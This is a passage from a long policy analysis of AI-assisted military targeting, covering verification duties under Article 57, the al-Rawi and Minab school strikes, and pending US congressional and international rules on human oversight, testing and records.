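The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol accepts that commanders cannot know every target personally, but says they must call for more information if they have even slight doubt. Voss gives the example of a signal that seems to come from a military radar. The staff can ask for a photograph of the place, which may confirm the radar and may also show a block of flats beside it. The same step works for an AI recommendation that nobody can explain, provided the photograph is new and a person rather than the program interprets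 it.

In a large war there may be no camera available. Voss expects many such requests to go unmet, and notes that commanders' lists of intelligence priorities rarely include civilian objects. The law does not require the impossible, but a staff that nominates more targets than it can check has caused part of the shortage itself, and it would be odd if that lowered the standard it had to meet. Opinio Juris argues that when software makes further precautions feasible, it can raise the legal standard for the force that owns it. For example, if Maven can find the date of the newest photograph in a second, a commander will struggle to argue that there was no time to check it.

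### What developers' tests leave out

A commander can reasonably rely on the supplier's tests in place of an explanation as long as the tests resemble the use, just as people rely on tests of medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands. Tests of language models mostly do not resemble their use in targeting.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey argue in Opinio Juris that companies mainly test their models to compare them with competitors' or to show what they can do in controlled, static conditions. The tests that decide whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover military decision support or the law of war. The usual tests also don't measure what a tired captain does with the model's answer when a colonel is waiting for it. Shoker and Dorsey would therefore test the model together with its data, screens and operators, the chain of command,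 and the pace of work.

Testing military systems has its own difficulties. Assaad and Dorsey think it almost impossible to assemble data that covers every aspect of a battlefield, and no simulation fully reproduces one. A system's use can also change after it is tested. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later adapted it for targeting, so an earlier test or legal review might cover a job the software no longer does.

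These are good reasons to distrust a single score, but some of the missing tests are easy to run. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A headquarters could do the same in exercises by inserting wrong recommendations at a known rate, on quiet shifts and busy ones, and counting how many reach the commander. This would measure how well staff catch wrong recommendations, whether or not anybody could explain the model.

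### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in western Iraq. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, was standing a few metres away, according to his family, and died.

Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify where there might be threats. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian, and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence dated 29 January 2025 that did not describe the circumstances. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) connected these facts in a joint investigation with The Independent. If the software contributed to this strike, this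 appears to be the first time any military has acknowledged killing a civilian in an AI-assisted attack.

The military's answers leave that open. A spokesperson first told the investigators that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second answer makes the first much less reassuring, since an investigation would find no indication of AI if nobody had recorded its use.

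The case is weak evidence that AI makes mistakes. The software may have had no part in this strike, or it may have correctly identified a militia's car while someone failed to notice a pedestrian. Airwars points out that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30 per cent in desert terrain like western Iraq, but we can infer little from that about one car. Al-Rawi's status is also somewhat disputed. Most sources told Airwars that he belonged to no armed group, though one listed him among a militia's dead.

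The case is much stronger evidence of a problem with record-keeping. Two years after a strike it had investigated, the military could not say whether software had helped choose the target. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, has since created a standard label for AI-produced intelligence. A label kept with the target folder would have shown investigators whether software was involved without anyone having to explain a neural network, but the harder question of whether the software's contribution was wrong would have remained. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and reports that the assessments have not so far examined the technology behind the choice of target.

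### The reply that people are opaque too

Defenders of the software can say that no one can trace a human judgement either. An analyst who says "that looked like a weapon" may not know which detail decided it, and may sincerely give a reason they thought of later. The sailors on the Vincennes were probably sincere when they reported that the aircraft was descending, but the ship's recordings contradict them.

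Software is easier to study after a mistake than a human analyst is, even if its inner workings remain obscure. If the force has kept the same version of the model and the same image, investigators can run it again. They can remove the fence from the image and see whether the label changes from "barracks" to "school", or test the model on a thousand similar buildings. They cannot rerun an analyst's decision in this way, because the analyst now knows the result of the strike.

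An analyst can also make use of an unexpected question. If a colleague asks whether today is a holiday, the analyst can realise that the quiet street means nothing. If 50 headquarters each have their own staff, they will have different blind spots, and one may catch another's error. If all 50 use the same model, they may all make the same mistake about the same type of building, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The machine scored 60 per cent against 84 for humans, although one member of the Maven team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

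The claim about better records is more convincing. In Hendrix, Manson says people told her that these systems could improve accountability because they tag every piece of data, so others can follow it through the process, and headquarters can see much more of what happens at the front. But she also says that, when she was reporting in 2023 and 2024, Maven's developers counted six points in their decision process where a person took part. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at a fourth the person was becoming a supervisor. The tags would therefore have to make up for the loss of people who could recall what they had seen and why they had doubted it.

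Records let people check a recommendation they cannot trace only if someone outside the unit can read them. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* calls for the decisions of operators, commanders and legal advisers to be recorded in a form that permits independent review. The 2019 strike near al-Baghdadi's compound shows what happens without such review. Maven's part in that attack became public only this year, in Manson's book, and Shabibi reports that the Pentagon never released the results of its second review. The survivor who lost his arm had disputed the official account for years without knowing that software had picked out the vehicle he was in.

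## The Minab school strike as a test of the three views

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war with Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school was next to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian paramilitary force, and American records still listed it as part of the base.

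The evidence strongly suggests that the United States carried out the strike, though it has not formally accepted responsibility and President Trump said on 7 March that the attack was "done by Iran". The research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and ProPublica notes that no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. A preliminary American inquiry also concluded in March that US forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon has kept its later findings secret, so the public account of how the school became a target comes largely from anonymous officials.

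### How the target record went out of date

The school building was once part of the base. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* describes satellite images in which the watchtowers are gone, the building has three public entrances, and a sports field is painted on the asphalt. The walls are blue and pink. The school was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, and had been visible online for years. The pupils, all of them civilians, were a mix of Guard officers' children and children from local families, as AP found.

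In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people who develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the entry. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

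Outdated imagery, which most accounts blame, may be only part of the explanation. The images behind the strike were reportedly seven years old, so they would date from about 2019, and a satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls and a football pitch. Someone who looked closely at the old images might therefore have recognised a school. The database label seems to have been older than the images, and reviewers may have seen what the label led them to expect.

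The Defense Intelligence Agency passed Central Command data that labeled the building as military. Officers there reportedly drew up the coordinates without checking the label against newer images, even though the platform staff use to develop targets displayed alerts to reverify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that commanders ignored repeated alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, attributes the decision to senior commanders who were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war. The alerts concerned the age of the intelligence, and no report suggests that any of them mentioned a school.

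Less is known about the remaining checks. A fixed target like this one probably came from a list that Central Command has compiled over decades and military lawyers have scrutinised. Reviewers normally look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike, and they can ask for software to compare old and new images if something seems odd. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, found it unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison. It is also unclear whether commanders requested the optional vetting by outside agencies, although a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told AP it was common knowledge there that the no-strike list was out of date.

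The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran describes the target differently. It found in September that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not verified it sufficiently, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the commander was believed to be somewhere on the base. But it matters which account explains the decision, because an attack on a particular person usually leaves less time for checks than an attack on a building that has been on file for years.

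### The attack and the dead

Bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and the school's staff started calling parents to come and collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country were closed. One father, whose account a neighbour relayed to AP, picked up his ten-year-old son, went on to the supermarket, and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

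Just Security puts the strike between 10:00 and 10:45. Witnesses in a record by Airwars (2026) put it at around 11:16 or 11:20. The later time fits better with a mother's memory that the teacher called at 11 and with the first social media posts shortly after 11:30. At least two missiles hit the school, or three by some accounts. Amnesty International found that guided weapons also struck 12 other structures in the Guard's compound.

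After the first missile, staff moved some of the children to a prayer room, and the second missile hit that part of the building. Just Security asks whether anybody looked at the result of the first strike before releasing the rest. A teacher and a pupil who survived each remembered a gap of less than a minute between the missiles. If they are right, nobody had time to reassess, and the precautions had to come before the launch. However, a Red Crescent doctor described the principal calling parents between the two explosions, which suggests a longer gap.

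Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet, so establishing the number of dead took months.

| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iranian state media, in the first days | 168 | Most |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156, including an unborn child | 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | More than 150 | About 120 |
| Airwars, latest count | 157 to 168 | 123 of the 157 identified by name |

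Some later reports give 168 children and 14 adults, probably by mistake, since 168 was the early total for children and adults together. The prosecutor's lower count is more credible than most wartime government figures because it reduced a number that Iran was already using in its propaganda. The prosecutor listed 73 boys and 47 girls, although many reports call the place a girls' school.

### Conflicting accounts of AI's part

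People suspected AI almost at once because US forces were using Maven, which included Claude, to plan the campaign. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said in March that people were to blame because intelligence staff had missed visible changes in the satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have prevented it. That is plausible for a program set up to search outside sources, but one that read only the military's own database would have repeated the error. Just Security warns that such a program might also have made the old label look like the result of analysis when it wasn't.

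Marta Bo, one of the scholars most worried about AI in targeting, also thought human error was the main factor. She called AI an unlikely primary cause in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026).

In September Bloomberg published an investigation that cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation, but its headline goes too far. The officials named several causes, including flawed intelligence, old images, cuts to civilian-harm staff and too much reliance on AI. The order for a large assault came in the last days of February, and staff used Maven to do work on target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some people at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence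 about the site, but it did not.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It later added functions to Maven that check for such deficiencies. The addition shows that Maven had lacked these functions, but not that Palantir had promised them before the strike.

The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. In both, the false label came from people and an old database. According to the September account, some staff also relied on software for a check it did not perform. Bo points out that such platforms let planners choose their data sets and can flag old data, and argues that failing to set them up properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. If Palantir is right about its own role, the armed forces had to assign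 the check to someone and make sure the staff knew who that was.

The lack of alerts from Maven is also hard to reconcile with the alerts that commanders bypassed. The alerts may have come from a different system, or senior commanders may have seen them while the people who relied on Maven did not. The two explanations would require different remedies, and the published reports do not show which is correct.

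### The withheld investigation

The formal investigation was supposed to take months and include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who fired the missiles, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). A general from outside Central Command submitted a report in April. Central Command then held on to it, and a US official told Cohen that the failures went back years and needed further examination.

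Members of Congress publicly demanded the findings of the Pentagon's Minab investigation on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump told Fox News that month that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. The Pentagon had not released the investigation by late September, and it does not appear to have done so since. After the 2021 Kabul strike, by comparison, it accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

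The military also left its standard damage assessment unfinished. Analysts completed the first two phases within a week and found that the United States had probably hit the school. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third phase, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike, and one said the Pentagon was "in damage control". A year earlier, a third-phase assessment had contradicted Trump's claim to have obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

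A US official gave Cohen another explanation, saying that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third phase and should not involve agencies with a role in the strike. This argument has some force, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong label. But it doesn't explain why Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed. Commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and could have used the information to avoid another mistake.

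The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir nevertheless made dozens of changes to the software after the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use. Central Command has also added more public information to the process and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

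These changes address the immediate fault, but Maven still cannot correct the official database, so the next program or ally to use the same entry may repeat the mistake. The new flags also help only if people heed them. Commanders bypassed the earlier alerts, and none of the reported changes makes it harder for a commander in a hurry to do so again.

### How the law on verification applies

How much checking Article 57 requires depends on the time and resources available, and both were ample here. The target was a fixed building that had been a school for about a decade, and newer images of it were on public sale. Just Security finds it difficult to reconcile the use of such old data with the duty to check. The late order for the assault is a weak excuse, because the United States and Israel chose when the war began.

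Whether the attack broke the rule of distinction is a separate question. Boothby (2026) says in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that the strike appears to have breached the bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects. The US position is more permissive, because an attack satisfies the rule if it is made in a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful. The skipped checks make that belief hard to call reasonable in this case. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attack could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake".

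Proportionality played little part in the strike, because staff who took the building for an unoccupied military facility would have expected almost no civilian deaths, and the attack would have passed the test. If the building had been correctly labeled as a school, the rule would have mattered a great deal, because the base next door was still a lawful target and roughly 260 pupils were beside it on a Saturday morning. Planners would have had to estimate what strikes on the base would do to the school, and the obvious precaution would have been to attack at night.

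Lawyers disagree about whether the strike was a war crime. Just Security argues that the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and that a mistake caused by old data falls well short of that. It considers a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law more realistic, because a prosecutor would only have to prove that someone had a duty to check and culpably neglected it. But in September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). In the mission's view, US forces attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

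The disagreement is partly about whether recklessness is enough and partly about what the commanders understood when they bypassed the alerts. An alert that a record is old does not identify any particular building as a school. But suppose a commander approves 300 targets with old records, and one in 100 such records describes a place that has since become civilian. The risk for each target is 1 per cent, but the chance of hitting at least one civilian place is about 95 per cent. A commander who considers each target separately may sincerely believe the risk is small. Lawfare argues that investigators should look beyond the people who approved the strike and ask whether Hegseth's dismantling of civilian-harm institutions helped make it possible.

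### What each view would have predicted

People who trust existing law and practice would expect a mistaken strike to happen because somebody skipped a step. The bypassed alerts fit this view well, and existing rules are enough to condemn what happened. Other facts fit poorly. The false label survived several routine reviews, so the process had also failed in calmer periods. Lawyers could not have caught the error from a folder in which the building was labeled military. Supporters of this view also say that a named person will answer for an attack, but nine months later the government has not publicly named anyone.

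Crootof and Lewis would have expected a case of mistaken identity, in a force that already had the correct information but had not passed it on. The reporting describes almost exactly that. The same kind of mistake occurred in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had relied on an outdated map.

The evidence that the recent staff cuts caused the strike is weaker. The analyst's note went astray in 2019, long before the cuts, and the no-strike list was also out of date before they began. Officials told Bloomberg that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, but a full team might have missed the school too. As a rough guide, reviewing 1,000 targets at half an hour each would take ten people 50 hours apiece, which is manageable before a planned war, but would take one person 500 hours. So the cuts probably removed a real chance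 of finding the school, though nobody can say how good that chance was.

There is little sign at Minab that software took over the weighing of deaths against military advantage, as scholars who think AI changes the judgement itself would have expected. No report says that Maven recommended the school as a target or judged the attack proportionate, and an officer with excellent judgement could have approved it on the information in the folder. The commanders who bypassed the alerts overrode a machine's warnings, which is the reverse of what automation bias predicts. The best evidence for these scholars' view is the report that some staff expected Maven to catch old intelligence. People may check less carefully when they believe a machine is also checking, even if it has recommended nothing. O'Connor reports a similar judgement from former officials about the war as a whole. They thought the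 software mostly did what it was programmed to do, but its users may have been unable to keep up.

### Why one strike cannot decide between them

Minab suits the advocates of several views because any one of several changes might have prevented the attack.

| Change before the attack | Whether it would have saved the school | Who would stress it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commanders act on the alerts | Probably, if staff then looked at a new image | Defenders of existing practice |
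| The analyst's tool feeds the target database | Probably, if somebody acted on the note | Crootof and Lewis |
| A full civilian-harm team reviews the list | Possibly, given enough time | Crootof and Lewis |
| Staff get hours for each target instead of minutes | Uncertain, since earlier reviews also missed it | Critics of AI-assisted targeting |
| Maven compares each entry with public maps | Probably, if somebody heeded the flag | Supporters of more AI |

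The strike required every check to fail, so singling out one of these failures as the real cause is not useful. Knowing which failures are common would be more useful, but that can't be learned from a single case.

A single terrible mistake is also weaker evidence about a targeting process than it seems. Suppose a good process gets 0.2 per cent of its targets wrong and a poor one gets 1 per cent wrong. Over 1,000 targets, the good process has an 86 per cent chance of at least one wrong target, and the poor process is almost certain to produce one. One known mistake therefore hardly distinguishes between them, even though the poor process makes mistakes five times as often. An outsider would need the number of mistakes, which nobody has published. The UN mission condemned one other American strike in the same report, on a sports complex in Lamerd, where 22 civilians died according to Global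 Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The Pentagon also hasn't disclosed how many schools its reviewers, or Maven, removed from the target lists before the war.

There is also no campaign fought without Maven to compare with this one. A slower staff might have attacked fewer places and never reached the school, or might have worked through the same old list and hit the school a week later. The withheld investigation could reduce this uncertainty by showing when staff approved the building as a target. If they approved it years ago and nobody opened the folder again, the software's speed had little to do with the original mistake. Hurried review becomes a much more convincing explanation if they approved it in the last days of February, while working through the list in Maven with the alerts on the screen.

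## What rules the experience has produced for AI-assisted targeting

American lawmakers began writing rules for military AI within weeks of the Minab strike. Much of what they proposed would write ordinary targeting practice into law, such as having a named commander, trained operators and a record of each decision. Other ideas are new, such as comparing a program's error rate with a person's. Few of the proposed rules clearly apply to software that only recommends targets, although US forces relied heavily on such software in Iran.

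### Six Senate bills

Elissa Slotkin introduced the first of six bills on the Pentagon's use of AI in March 2026, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, and the other five followed in May and June. All the sponsors are Democrats except Tom Cotton, a Republican. Just Security compared the bills and found that they strongly agree that the Pentagon should test its systems, but that none fully defines how much human control is enough.

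| Sponsors | Human approval | Operator training | Testing | Records | Prohibitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coons and Reed | Oversight and manual override until a system is reliable enough | Operators must understand the system | Throughout a system's life | Monitoring and reports after deployment | Some domestic surveillance |
| Schiff | One commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks | Training reviewed every quarter | Realistic conditions with civilians present | Target data, program logic, operators' actions | Tracking people in the US without a warrant; inferring race or religion; removing people from nuclear decisions |
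| Slotkin | "Appropriate" human judgement over lethal autonomous weapons | No general rule | Comparison with trained operators, for waivers only | Notice to Congress of each waiver | Nuclear launch; baseless domestic surveillance; autonomous killing without that judgement |
| Gillibrand | A person reviews uncertain or odd outputs | Operators must understand the system | Throughout a system's life | Audit trail for high-risk uses; contractors report incidents within days | Choosing targets for nuclear weapons |
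| Kelly | Operators can supervise, intervene and stop the weapon | Certification, and checks of manual target identification | Independent certification, including attempts to fool the system | Target data, program logic, operators' actions, near misses | Fielding unsupervised autonomous weapons without certification |
| Kelly and Cotton | – | Study of how AI affects operators' skills | – | – | – |

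The study that Kelly and Cotton want could be useful, because officers who rely on software for years may lose the skill to catch its mistakes. Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* addresses the same problem through regular tests of whether operators can still identify targets by hand.

Early in the Afghan war, a four-star general approved every bomb, but that practice does not scale well. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would make the highest-ranking officer in command of a system responsible for its attacks and require that officer to exercise ultimate control over the use of force. At 1,000 targets a day, a general could comply only by approving whole classes of attacks at once, which the bill seems to allow.

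The bills also focus on weapons. Schiff's bill covers weapon systems that recommend targets but exempts systems that "are not weapon systems", and the Pentagon could probably argue that Maven falls under this exemption. Systems whose only purpose is to identify potential targets are also exempt from most of the bill's requirements, though not from testing. Kelly's bill is broader. Its rules on design and records apply to any "artificial intelligence capability", but only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the certification that gives the bill its force applies only to autonomous weapons.

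Schiff's bill has the toughest sanction. About a year after enactment, the Pentagon would have to stop using any covered system it could not certify. But the same clause provides for a written justification of "continued use of the system" while engineers fix it, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon would have to stop using the system in the meantime.

### Slotkin's comparison with trained operators

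Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement and supervision. In extraordinary circumstances, the defence secretary could waive the ban for up to a year at a time, but would have to certify that the system departs from the commander's intent no more often than trained operators do in an equivalent job under equivalent conditions. The act would require this comparison only for waivers, not for military AI in general.

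Testers can make such a comparison for narrow tasks. Maven would have failed it on the Pentagon's 2024 figures for identifying objects. Smaller error rates require more test cases. Suppose operators misidentify 2 per cent of targets and a program's true rate is 1 per cent. Testers would need roughly 1,000 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, at the usual standard of statistical evidence, that the program's rate is below 2 per cent. They would need another 1,000 cases to test it in snow, and more again to test it in cities.

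The human side of the comparison is harder to establish. The bill refers to the "documented error rate" of trained operators, but armed forces have rarely checked their forecasts and target files against what investigators later found. Proportionality judgments have no error rate to document, because officers disagree about which answers are errors.

Judging a strike by "commander intent" can also miss a misidentified target. At Minab the commanders apparently intended to destroy the building on their list, and the missiles destroyed it, so by that measure the strike contained no error. Slotkin's bill partly addresses this by requiring the test results sent to Congress to cover misidentified targets as well. Testers would then have to compare the target with what was really there rather than with the target folder.

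### Schiff's tests with civilians present

Schiff's bill requires tests in realistic environments that include "realistic civilian presence, activities, actions, and reactions". The requirement draws on operational testing, in which ordinary troops test a weapon in conditions close to combat, and on the finding that much civilian harm was to people nobody expected to be there. Testers can count how many of those people a program finds and how many it mistakes for fighters. But the bill does not define "realistic" or set a passing score.

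A test that includes civilians can still miss the danger to them if they make up too small a share of the people tested. Suppose a program flags 90 per cent of fighters and 2 per cent of civilians. In a mock village with 100 of each, it flags 90 fighters and 2 civilians, so about 2 per cent of the people it flags are civilians. In a town where only 200 of 10,000 men are fighters, the same program would flag 180 fighters and 196 civilians.

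Testers could make their tests more realistic by replaying past strikes, using the images and reports that staff had at the time, and checking whether the program detects a family in the target building. The incident database that the Pentagon abandoned in its cuts to civilian harm mitigation would have been a natural source of cases.

Schiff's bill nearly addresses hurried review. Under it, testing "may include" checks on whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a recommendation. Changing "may" to "shall" would make this the most useful clause in any of the six bills, because testers could measure how many wrong recommendations operators catch at different speeds.

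### The House proposal on planning software

A proposal in the House of Representatives addresses decision support more directly. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, currently leaves out systems that are not weapons. The proposal would make the Pentagon extend the policy to AI systems meant to inform or "materially influence" decisions about using force. It lists operational planning, target development, the choice of munitions and recommendations to attack. The extended policy would almost certainly cover Maven.

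Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He argued that a conventional planning staff has built-in checks because its members have different expertise. A program may take the same factors into account, but nobody can easily see how it weighed them.

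Just Security found the proposal in section 1524 of the House bill shortly before the vote. The revised policy would have to cover human responsibility, audit trails, testing, training and ways for people to intervene. It would also have to sort systems into categories with different limits. The Pentagon would still write the policy and decide how strict to make it. It could satisfy a requirement for "human intervention" by providing a cancel button, even if operators had no time to use it.

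A separate House bill has a more specific safeguard. The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, introduced on 17 July by two Democrats and a Republican, would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years (Axios, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). Intelligence staffs have long looked for a second, independent source, and this rule would stop commanders from relying on one AI program to catch its own mistakes.

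The rule might not have protected the school in Minab, because the official target database, a non-AI source, labelled the school as military. To help there, the rule would have to require recent as well as independent evidence and apply to targets that people had nominated.

### The unfinished defence bill

None of the Senate bills has to pass on its own, because Congress can add their provisions to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill it passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for 2027 on 10 June. Its AI provisions largely follow Coons and Reed's bill and include substantial parts of Kelly's (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted them.

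The draft requires the Pentagon to design and use autonomous weapons and targeting AI so that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It divides systems into two levels of risk, requires more human judgement for the higher one, and mandates training in how to question or override a program. It also creates a repository of failures and near misses. The committee kept Slotkin's three bans but dropped the waiver, which made the ban on autonomous killing stricter and removed the comparison with trained operators. It also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

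The full House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. According to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, most Democrats voted against it because of the war with Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason. House Republicans had also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft in mid-October. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reports that on 12 November Democrats were trying to remove a measure on technology cooperation with Israel. At that point neither the House proposal on planning software nor the Senate's AI provisions had become law. Negotiators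 usually agree on a final text in December or January and could drop either. The delay had more to do with the war and voting rules than with AI, which is mildly encouraging for supporters of the provisions.

### What the rules borrow and what they leave out

Most of the proposed rules have a clear precedent, and most inherit a weakness from it.

| Type of rule | Past practice behind it | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
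| Human approval | Validation boards and approval levels | No minimum time or list of what the approver must examine |
| Operator training | Proficiency checks and training on cognitive bias | Little on how to counter automation bias |
| Testing | Operational tests and legal reviews of weapons | No passing score for protecting civilians |
| Records | Target folders and strike reports | No guaranteed access for outside investigators |
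| Prohibitions | No-strike lists and rules of engagement | Almost all software that recommends targets |
| Incident repository | Aviation safety reporting | Harm from software that worked as designed |

Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to model its repository on aviation safety reporting. It goes further than most by including wrong targets that nobody attacked, since a near miss can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. But staff might never report a false label that the program displayed correctly, because the program did not malfunction. Just Security notes that none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of how an AI system affects civilians before deployment, or a review after it contributes to civilian harm. Kelly's bill would also create a permanent civilian harm office, but does not link it to the rules on AI. The office could also lose its staff, as the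 earlier centre did while it still existed by statute.

None of the bills limits how fast people may approve targets. A minimum review time long enough for a building in a city would be too long for a radar on a hilltop. But armed forces limit how long aircrew may fly without rest, even though some pilots could safely fly longer. A similar rule could cap how many populated targets a reviewer may approve in a shift. The cap would be based on exercises in which testers insert wrong recommendations, and it would rise if better software helped reviewers catch more of them.

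Independent audit is also weak. The Senate draft gives much of the testing, a new and difficult job, to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon office separate from the teams that build weapons. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Stopping after serious harm

The law requires a commander to call off an attack on discovering that the target is civilian, but it does not require the force to stop using the process that selected the target. Brian Hudson proposes a rule that would in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of what the system did. The Red Cross has made a milder recommendation,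 that forces review their operations and retest or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about reliability or legality.

Hudson takes the idea from software companies, some of which stop releasing new features when failures exceed an agreed limit. Air forces offer a closer precedent. After a crash, they sometimes ground all aircraft of the same type until they know whether the others have the same fault, without first proving that anyone was to blame.

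The proposal would need a careful trigger. Maven supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so suspending it everywhere would have disrupted the whole campaign, and an enemy could try to cause such a suspension by falsely reporting civilian deaths. It helps that Hudson would suspend only comparable missions. After Minab, the Pentagon could have suspended attacks on fixed buildings with old records and kept attacking missile launchers that crews could see. Even a quick pause would have come after many of the planned strikes, because American analysts found within a week that US forces had probably hit the school, but those forces had already struck about 2,000 targets in the first four days.

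A stop rule also depends on good records. The US military could not say whether AI had helped select the target when Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi died in Iraq in 2024, so nobody would have known which system to suspend.

### Rules outside the United States

In June 2026 diplomats, companies and campaigners met in Geneva for informal exchanges on military AI under a resolution of the UN General Assembly. In its briefing for the meetings, Human Rights Watch proposed a moratorium and also called on states to develop common practices for testing, legal review, audits and reviews after attacks, and to write into their doctrine how they would maintain civilian protection when using AI. It considered earlier international statements on "responsible" military AI too abstract, because they could obscure duties that states already have.

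The briefing covers decision support and deliberately leaves out autonomous weapons, for which Human Rights Watch wants a separate treaty. Governments may have moved closer to one in November, when they decided in Geneva to develop rules on autonomous weapons.

Under the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, this decision does not cover software that recommends targets for a person to approve. The drafters could still affect such software indirectly when they set how much a person must do before a weapon stops counting as autonomous. If a single click is enough, a force could avoid the new rules by adding an operator who approves every target.

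Britain has published more detailed rules than most countries. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence guidance that Sari and Evans found thin on the law, applies to military AI in general, not only to autonomous weapons. But the ministry can change it without a vote in Parliament. In 2025, British forces tested Project ASGARD, a prototype targeting system, at a NATO exercise in Estonia. Human Rights Watch notes that its promoters said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes and help to double the army's lethality. For ASGARD, the most important test of the guidance will be whether it leads the army to measure how that speed affects review.

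### The military objection to binding limits

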